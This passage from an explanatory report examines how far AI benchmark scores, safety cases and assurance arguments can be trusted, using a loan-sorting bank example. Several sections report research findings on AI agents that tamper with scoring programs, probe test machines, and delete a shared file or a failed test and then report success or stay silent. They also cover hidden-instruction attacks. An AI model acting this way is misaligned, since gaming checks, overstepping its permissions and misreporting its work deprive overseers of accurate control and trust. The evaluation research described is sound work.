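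Li and colleagues' evidence comes from only two small models, and they do not claim that other audits fail as often. Correlation studies, a different kind of audit, can have similar faults. Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks, four of which had produced unreliable rankings, probably because some models gave good answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. They found the problem by comparing their rankings with those from an earlier project.

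### Whether an imperfect benchmark can still be useful

Defenders of benchmarks reply that a measure can be useful without a theory behind it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark may still show whether a change to a model had an effect, even if it is unfit as a label for a broad ability. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) similarly argues that people should treat scores "neither as meaningless nor as self-sufficient", because they remain useful but need additional auditing.

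Even if a benchmark does not measure what it claims to, its scores may still put models in the right order. This is plausible for broad ability, since rankings on ability tests agree closely, but less so for specific jobs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language models as graders of other models' answers, using three benchmarks. Ten of the models changed rank by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one and nineteenth on another, partly because the first rewarded agreement with people's preferences and the second rewarded objective correctness. A bank choosing an automatic grader could therefore choose well or badly depending on which ranking it used.

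A better version is that a score can predict results whatever it measures. The loan-sorting bank could test this by running five models on its own 1,000 files. If they came in exactly the same order as on a public benchmark, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times, the bank would have some reason to use the public score to shortlist the next model. But this doesn't really answer the critics, because prediction is one of the kinds of evidence that Wallach and colleagues ask for, and the bank would have had to supply it because the benchmark's makers had not. Only field studies could show whether scores predict results in actual use.

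The best reply to this view is that narrow tests can avoid the problem. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) advises evaluators to decide first whether a claim is about a construct, such as intelligence, or a criterion, something they can check more directly. The claim that the model notices when the tax return is missing is about a criterion. The bank can check the file and count the model's mistakes without a theory of document understanding.

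This answers much of the criticism for the bank's own tests, though the bank still has to define "complete" and choose files that represent its work. The problem also returns if someone reads more into the result than was tested. Managers who heard that the model had passed might conclude that it "understands loan documents" and use it to summarise contracts, which nobody had tested. Bean and colleagues make a similar distinction about GSM8K, which they consider generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly so for logical reasoning.

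### What a benchmark's makers would have to show

Stanford HAI suggests in *Validating Claims About AI* that policymakers ask what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Answering the third question takes most of the work and would require a benchmark's makers to show several things.

A benchmark's makers would need to define the property they want to measure, state what the definition leaves out, and explain how they chose the items. They should also look for other reasons why a model might fail. If a test requires answers in a strict format, Bean and colleagues recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries, so that a model with the right answer doesn't lose points for formatting errors. Reading a sample of wrong answers would also help. If most mistakes on a "reasoning" test came from missing facts, the makers would have to change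 the test or its name. They should also keep some items unpublished, since a model may have seen the public ones in training.

Next, the makers would compare their benchmark with others. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on powerful graphics processors to collect their results, but they have published the data, so the makers of a new benchmark could run some of the same models on it and check whether it agrees more with its own group of benchmarks than with any other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that testers have better grounds to predict how a model will do on new but related tasks when several benchmarks agree with one another and differ from tests of other abilities. Only 35% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review compared a benchmark with others of its kind.

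Finally, the makers would have to show that the score predicts something outside the test, and consider how people will use the score. A bank that treats a model's BBQ accuracy as proof of fairness, for example, might skip its own check for unequal treatment of applicants. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence of validity in one context doesn't automatically carry over to another. They also say the standard should be higher when more is at stake, though they set no fixed threshold for how much evidence is enough.

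## The view that tests are partial evidence within a wider argument

A bank can seldom wait for a benchmark's makers to show all of this. It has to decide using a vendor's score and some tests of its own. People who treat tests as partial evidence would have the bank write down what it needs to believe about the loan sorter, break the argument for that belief into steps, and ask which steps each test supports. The result is called an assurance argument, or a safety case if the claim is about safety.

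On this view, the bank's 1,000 test files support a claim about how often the loan sorter makes mistakes on files like those. They do not validate the sorter by themselves, because the bank needs other grounds for everything else it assumes.

### The parts of an argument

An assurance argument starts from a claim, such as "few incomplete files will reach a lending decision". Sub-claims are statements that would together make the claim true, and evidence supports each of them. Assumptions connect the evidence to the sub-claims, for example that the test files resemble next year's files. Rebuttals, which safety engineers call defeaters, are reasons a step might be wrong.

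According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a chart with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues complain that in one chart for an AI system, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute put evidence directly under the claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument explaining why the evidence supported the claim.

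### Safety cases for advanced AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential proposal for AI in *Safety Cases*. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as terrorists using a model to develop a bioweapon. For them, a safety case is an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

The procedure has six steps. Developers describe the whole system and its setting, list the outcomes they cannot accept, and justify their assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. They then divide the system into parts, assess the risk from each part alone, and finally assess the risk from the parts acting together.

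Developers may argue that the system is too weak to cause the harm (inability), that restrictions would prevent the harm (control), that the system behaves well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference).

An inability argument depends heavily on tests, yet a test result is only one part of it. To argue that a model cannot help anyone make a bioweapon, developers have to establish that:

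1. a red team has worked out how someone might use the model for this purpose;
2. the team has designed safe substitute tasks, such as questions about bioweapon development, that any model able to help would manage;
3. the model fails those tasks, even after extra training on them;
4. the extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it;
5. the model will not gain the ability while it is in use;
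6. the red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the people who would misuse the model.

Only item 3 is a test result. Developers need the other five items to get from that result to a conclusion about safety. Clymer and colleagues think item 6 could be hard to justify, because no red team will think of every strategy.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think this approach starts too late. They say AI developers mostly argue that a finished system is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but that is one step among many.

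For the loan-sorting bank, the equivalent decisions include which documents to list in the prompt and whether an officer reads each file. If the bank started writing its argument only after testing, it might find that it had made these choices for convenience and had no justification to record.

Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers can already produce rudimentary safety cases, but that it is hard to predict whether and how advanced systems will cause harm because they are opaque and have open-ended uses. The loan sorter is equally opaque, but its safety case is much easier to write because it has only one use.

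### An argument for the loan sorter

The main claim has to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in robots, recommends that the claim identify the system's version, tasks and operating conditions, who has authority over the system, and how much risk is acceptable. The bank might write: "Over the next year, the current version of the loan sorter, used with the current prompt on mortgage and personal-loan files, will let no more than 200 incomplete files reach a lending decision."

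Suppose the model got 100 of the bank's 1,000 test files wrong, and 15 of those errors were incomplete files that it passed. At 20,000 files a year, that rate means 300 such errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 150 to 450. Suppose also that officers again caught 70 of 100 planted errors, for a catch rate of 61% to 79%. The argument could then run as follows:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What tests contribute | Possible rebuttal |
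|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes at most 500 incomplete files a year | 15 such errors in 1,000 files | Most of the support | Branch managers chose tidy files |
| Officers catch at least 60% of them | 70 of 100 planted errors caught | Most of the support | Officers and the model miss the same blurred pages |
| Every passed file goes to an officer | Routing software, staff rota | A quick check that the routing works | Managers drop the check in busy weeks |
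| Next year's files will resemble the test files | Sampling records, lending plans | Little before launch | The bank starts lending to small businesses |
| The system will not change without a retest | Vendor contract, change log | Retests can detect a change | The vendor updates the model without notice |

If all five sub-claims are true, at most 200 files (40% of 500) get past the officers. The best estimate is 90 files (30% of 300). Tests support the two numerical steps well but provide very little support for the claim about next year's files, which depends on what the bank plans to do and who applies for loans.

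The bank must also consider how doubts combine. If it were 90% sure of each of the five sub-claims, and the doubts were independent, it could be only 59% (0.9⁵) sure that all five were true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem in part of a safety case about cyberattacks, where 95% confidence in the whole part required 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components.

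They add that other structures may do better, such as several different arguments supporting one claim. If two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, the chance that at least one was sound would be 96%. That figure holds only if the arguments are independent. If the bank took both its test files and its planted errors from the same three branches, one unusual branch could skew both arguments.

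### One failure can refute a claim

Suppose the vendor claims that its model never obeys instructions hidden in an attachment. If the bank finds one attachment whose hidden instructions the model obeys, the claim is false, however many other tests the model passed. The bank must first confirm the failure by reading the attachment and the model's answer, since a fault in the scoring program can look like a fault in the model.

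Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. These results disprove any claim that one of the five never cheats. But a single failure doesn't show how often a model fails, and a bank might reasonably accept a model that fails once in a million files.

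A single failure counts much more against a claim that a model never does something than a clean set of results counts for it, and the number of tests limits how low a failure rate the bank can infer. Clymer and colleagues point out that developers can easily demonstrate that a model has an ability but cannot as easily show that it lacks one, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt or might be hiding what it can do. They therefore want extra training before anyone concludes that an ability is missing.

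### Detecting a change between versions

Tests that cover only part of a model's work can still show that something has changed. Suppose the vendor updates its model, and the bank reruns its 1,000 files. The number of correct answers falls from 900 to 890. The bank can't tell from those totals whether the new version is worse, because they don't show how many individual answers changed. Here are two updates that would both produce this fall:

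| | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Unchanged | Net change | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 15 | 5 | 980 | −10 | 2.2 |
| Update B | 25 | 15 | 960 | −10 | 1.6 |

If an update made the model neither better nor worse, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ files that broke and $c$ that the update fixed, the difference $b-c$ would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$. McNemar's test compares the observed difference with that figure:

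$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}, \qquad \frac{15-5}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 2.2, \qquad \frac{25-15}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 1.6$$

By convention, a value above 1.96 counts as a real change. A harmless update would produce a gap at least as large as Update A's about 2.5% of the time, and at least as large as Update B's about 11% of the time. The formula leaves out files that both versions got right or both got wrong, because they do not help show which version is better.

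Researchers often use slightly more cautious versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the gap before dividing, which would lower the two values to 2.0 and 1.4. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish model, calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly. That method gives chances of about 4% for Update A and 15% for Update B, so the conclusions stay the same.

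Pairing the files makes a large difference. If the bank had tested the two versions on separate sets of 1,000 files, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1000}+\frac{0.89\times0.11}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. A fall of 1 point would then give a $z$ of only 0.7, since one set might simply contain harder files. When both versions answer the same files, the difficulty is the same for each, and the standard error for Update A drops to 0.45 points. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, because the evaluator gets it without running any more tests. The gain is largest when the two models tend to agree on which questions are hard, as two versions of one model usually will.

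The bank can do this only if it keeps the answer to every file. The statistical software *evalci* has separate methods for users who have only published totals, and those methods cannot use pairing. A vendor that reports only a fall from 90% to 89% has therefore left out the individual answers a buyer would need to tell Update A from Update B.

The lack of a significant change doesn't prove that nothing changed. For Update B, the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.2 points to a decline of 2.2 points, or from about 50 fewer errors a year to about 450 more. Random sampling may also explain some of the changed answers, and the bank could reduce that noise by running each file several times under both versions.

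Someone should also read the files that broke. If all 15 that broke under Update A lacked a tax return, the bank would have found a specific fault, which would matter more than the one-point fall.

### Comparing products

A buyer can compare products by giving them the same test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies benchmarking as comparative evidence. This evidence may show that one product did better than another, but a bank needs a separate argument that the better product is good enough.

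A recent example is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in early December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that it ran each scenario variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

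| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results are good evidence that the models at the bottom cheat far more than those at the top in scenarios like these. The gap is much too large to be chance. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. A company choosing a model for similar work would have good reason to leave Gemini 3.8 Flash off its shortlist.

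The evidence is much weaker for models with similar results. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal, so its true rate could be almost as high as Neon's measured 8.0%. Buyers who compare many models are also likely to find some differences by chance. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false difference 54% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that ranking claims need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

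An average over 25 scenarios can hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model might be safe for a buyer whose work looks nothing like that scenario. Gray Swan publishes its data for each scenario, so a buyer can check where a model cheated.

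The tracker doesn't show how often any of these models would make mistakes or cheat on loan files. The loan sorter has no shared files to delete or score to tamper with. It reads documents from strangers, so the bank should care more about Gray Swan's benchmark for hidden instructions. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more than the leaders but were among the best at resisting these attacks.

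A low cheating rate may not last when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat accepted.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such a model would cause more serious trouble where the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but the cheating rates alone do not establish it. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

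### Measuring safeguards and guiding monitoring

A bank can measure how much a safeguard helps by running the same tests with and without it. Kouremetis (2026) did this in *Every Model Cheats* with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Each model attempted each task under three prompts: the ordinary one, one that told it to solve the task legitimately, and one that also listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 74% by the formula Garcia-Lorite and Merino used for their music experiment.

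The average does not show that the warnings seemed to increase cheating in four models. With only 23 attempts per model under each prompt, one extra cheat raises a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points, so some of these increases may be due to chance. The models that still cheated also changed their methods. Fewer searched the web for answers, and more probed the computers that ran the test. A bank that tested only for web searches would have overestimated how well its safeguard worked.

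The experiment also casts doubt on the benchmark scores. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Using a pass rate as evidence of ability assumes that the model passed without cheating, and an assurance argument should state that assumption so that someone can check it.

A failure found in testing remains useful after launch because it gives monitoring staff something specific to look for. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 real sessions for cases where coding agents overstated their success or evaded monitoring. Severe cases of each occurred in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete, which a monitor that read only the final report would have missed.

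At the loan-sorting bank, a stress test might show that the model misreads photographed documents. If 5% of files contain photographs, the bank's weekly random sample of 50 files would include only two or three such files. Staff could check another 20 photographed files each week, but they would have to report those results separately, because adding them to the random sample would make the model look worse than it is on ordinary files.

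### Whether the argument disguises weak evidence

Critics worry that an assurance argument can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the bank's managers decide to buy the loan sorter and then hire a consultant to write the argument. The consultant puts the vendor's 90% score under the sub-claim "the model reads loan files accurately", and the chart looks complete. A busy executive may not notice that the vendor's 500 test items include no loan files.

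Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", meaning a document that exists to approve a decision somebody has already made. Clymer and colleagues cite a similar concern about safety cases from a review of the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to create an "illusion of rigor".

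Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms apply to safety cases done badly. A proper one, they say, gathers evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired, so the method already calls for the evidence Greenblatt demands. As a more specific remedy, *Defeater Cards* proposes that anyone who dismisses a rebuttal should record the reason, so that a reviewer can check it. If the consultant had written "the vendor's items may not resemble our files" and then dismissed it, the executive could have asked why.

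This reply is only partly convincing. It explains how to write a good argument, but not how to stop people writing bad ones. Feakins and colleagues also rely mainly on the long record of safety cases in other industries. They admit that this record does not justify using safety cases for AI if developers adopt the name but drop the techniques that made the method work.

Much therefore depends on whether someone independent challenges the argument. Barrett and colleagues want critics from both inside and outside the developer. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that a regulator judge between it and the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that bodies such as Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them.

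A bank that sorts loan files probably doesn't need two full documents. It could ask a validator from outside the project to spend a few days looking for the weakest step in the loan sorter's argument. That step is probably the claim that officers catch at least 60% of the errors. The claim rests on a test with 100 planted files, the lower end of the confidence interval is 61%, and the officers may have been more alert than usual during the test.

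## Whether test results can be reproduced

Anyone who bases an assurance argument on a score assumes that repeating the test would give much the same result. But a score of 90% might hold up when the vendor reruns its 500 items, drop when the bank runs them itself, and drop again on 500 new items of the same kind.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can get different answers, because computers round as they add, so a total can depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it ends with 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

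A server processes many customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A customer who sends the same prompt at a quiet hour and at a busy one can therefore get slightly different probabilities. This difference can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely.

Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a trial with a smaller model, the change increased the time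 needed to produce 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same method. A bank that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore reproduce its answers exactly, but a customer of a commercial service depends on what the vendor offers. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter the answers. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are especially sensitive because an early rounding difference can change the working that follows.

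Exact repetition would help the bank find out what an update had changed, since chance could no longer explain a different answer. It would not make the model sort files more accurately, because the model could overlook the same tax return every time.

### How far a score moves between runs

Much of the variation in single answers cancels out over 500 items, but how much remains depends on the model. For example, a consistent model and an erratic one could both average 90% on the vendor's test. The consistent model always gets the same 450 items right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores exactly 90% every time. The erratic model always gets 400 items right and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and two of its runs will usually differ by no more than 2.8 points. If the vendor got 91% and the bank 89%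 with the erratic model, the difference would not suggest that either had made a mistake.

Statisticians split the variance of the answers into a part between items, $B$, which reflects how much harder some items are than others, and a part within items, $W$, which reflects inconsistency on the same item. With $n$ items and $K$ runs of each, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

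| | $B$ | $W$ | Margin of error, one run | Margin of error, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 0.09 | 0 | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Erratic model | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |

Running the test once would not distinguish the two models. Ten runs would narrow the margin of error for the erratic model, but no number of runs could bring it below about 1.8 points, because the test has only 500 items. An evaluator who treated ten runs of 500 items as 5,000 separate items would report a margin of 0.8 points, which is too small for either model.

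NIST's *New Report*, which announced AI 800-3 in February 2026, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other requires judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently across repeated runs, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on new questions for the table task, and more on repeated runs for the logic task.

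These findings help the case for behavioural testing, because an evaluator who runs each item several times and keeps the results can use ordinary statistics to measure how often a model answers correctly or incorrectly.

### Items that come in groups

Grouped items cause a larger error, and repeated runs don't reduce it. Suppose the vendor wrote its 500 items as 50 documents with ten questions each. If the model misreads a document, it will probably get several of that document's questions wrong. The correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency. It is 0 if a mistake on one question does not make mistakes on the document's other questions more likely, and 1 if the model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong.

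With groups of $m$ items, the variance of the score grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$$

The margin of error grows by a factor of 1.92, the square root of 3.7, from 2.6 points to about 5.1. The 500 items give as much information as about 135 independent ones. At 20,000 files a year, the bank should expect between roughly 1,000 and 3,000 mistakes, instead of the 1,480 to 2,520 given by the simple formula.

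More questions about the same documents would hardly help. If the vendor doubled them to 20 per document, the extra 500 questions would add only as much information as about 14 independent items, compared with 135 if it wrote ten questions on each of 50 new documents instead.

A report that ignores how questions are grouped can make a sound result look irreproducible. Someone might write 500 new questions on 50 new documents, get 86%, and conclude that the vendor's 90% was false. Two scores that far apart would be unusual if the questions were independent, but because they are grouped by document, the scores could easily differ by 7 points by chance.

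### Right once and right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested repeated runs and small changes of wording together in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

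| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged only 86% when they had to be right in all 16 tries. Some of this drop is expected, because 16 tries give a model more chances to make a mistake than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across prompts, it would answer a prompt correctly all 16 times only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong.

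Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. A single run would usually reveal the consistent failures if the test included the right prompts, but it could easily miss the intermittent ones.

The variants were no harder than the originals, yet failing one prompt barely predicted failing the others in its family. For the 12 best models, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20. In most families where one of these models failed at all, it failed only one of the four prompts. If the loan sorter is similar, a correct answer on one file is limited evidence that it will get a nearly identical file right.

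Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept prompts that had defeated at least one earlier model, so the 86% does not estimate how consistent these models are in ordinary use. They never asked people to answer 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare it with. People who tried the original prompts a single time got 90.8% right.

Those who would rather control a model's use can cite this study, because a process that fails whenever the model makes one mistake cannot depend on a score of 97%. But the study also weakens their case, because its tests revealed the inconsistency without access to the inside of the models. A bank could use the same method on families of loan files.

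The scoring rule also affected the score. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of runs, and the researchers counted each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as correct would have raised its score on 16 tries from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### One model with two scores

Different testers often use different setups, which can change a model's score considerably. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) pointed out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But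 Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize published a fuller comparison for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

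| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each setup, but they come from different effort levels. When both setups use high effort, the gap is even larger, at 54.8% against 99.9%. The setup also changes how much effort appears to matter. Choosing low effort instead of max lowers the score by 45 points in the standard setup and by less than one point in the adapted setup.

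OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in July, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by discarding its reasoning. That model had scored 7.8% under the official conditions, and ARC Prize replied that it standardises the conditions to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, many people compared its 99.9% with the older model's 7.8%, a comparison that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised. In the same standard setup as the older model, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

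ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them. This is the right solution because the standard score shows how models compare when they all get the same tools, while the adapted score shows what a customer might achieve with the features the vendor sells. A bank that builds on the vendor's service may use only some of those features, so neither score is quite the one it needs. This favours the view that a test is partial evidence, since the score describes a model together with its setup, and anyone who relies on it has to explain why the bank's setup is similar enough.

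Small differences in setup can matter too. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) cites research in which prompt formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case, but nobody can rule out a smaller shift if the report leaves out the exact prompt.

### Models that change or disappear

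An outsider who has the prompt, the items and the scoring code still can't repeat a test if the model has been retired. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their prompts in the summer of 2026. By the time they ran the full evaluation, Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left the older model out of the results. A tester who didn't notice the switch could have published the new model's score under the old model's name.

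Baltes and colleagues warn that vendors also change commercial models without changing the version name. They describe an attempt to reproduce software engineering papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 85 papers about language models, 18 used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five reruns fully reproduced the original results. So incomplete materials, which authors could have prevented, were a bigger obstacle than changed results.

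Baltes and colleagues recommend that researchers include an open model as a baseline. Anyone can keep a copy of one and run it again years later. If the open model's score stays the same and the commercial model's does not, the commercial model has probably changed. If both scores change, the problem is more likely in the test.

All this supports the claim that banks cannot validate a purchased model, but mainly for commercial services that do not let customers stay on a fixed version.

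### Attempts that nobody publishes

A published score may be the best of many test results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

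Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if every score was measured fairly. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true value. The real versions probably differed in quality, so choosing the top scorer would also have produced some real gain. Separating that gain from luck would require a new round of votes on the chosen version.

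Singh and colleagues also found that developers had unequal access to the data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all votes and prompts, while 83 open models together received about 30%. A developer that sees more prompts can tune its models to what the Arena's users like. The Arena's operators disputed several of the findings.

A vendor that tunes its prompt on the test's 500 items inflates its score. A rerun with the same prompt and items would reproduce the inflated score, so only new items would reveal the problem. If the vendor held no items back, it should at least disclose how many prompts it tried. Kelly and colleagues set a good example by publishing results for all 52 combinations of model and reasoning effort that they ran.

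### What independent testers add

An independent tester has less reason to pick the best result and can run every vendor's model under the same conditions. Such tests are rare, as the collection by Reuel and colleagues showed, partly because they are expensive. The 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each.

Independent testers also make choices that change the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reruns a programming benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers. A model that solved 400 of the 500 would score 80% on the full set and anywhere from 79.3% to 82.6% on the 484, depending on which tasks Epoch AI left out. Epoch AI also made major changes to its test software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the changes are not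 directly comparable. It discloses both facts, so readers can take them into account.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new US government programme in which NIST tests models on data they have not seen before. It will start with models that process images as well as text. The programme could check a vendor's claims, but NIST, like any outside laboratory, could not give the bank effective challenge.

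### What NIST asks evaluators to report

NIST issued two non-binding documents on benchmark testing in early 2026. The first, AI 800-2, is a draft of practices for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the practices cover defining the aim and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to make results comparable, guard against cheating by the model, state the uncertainty and qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

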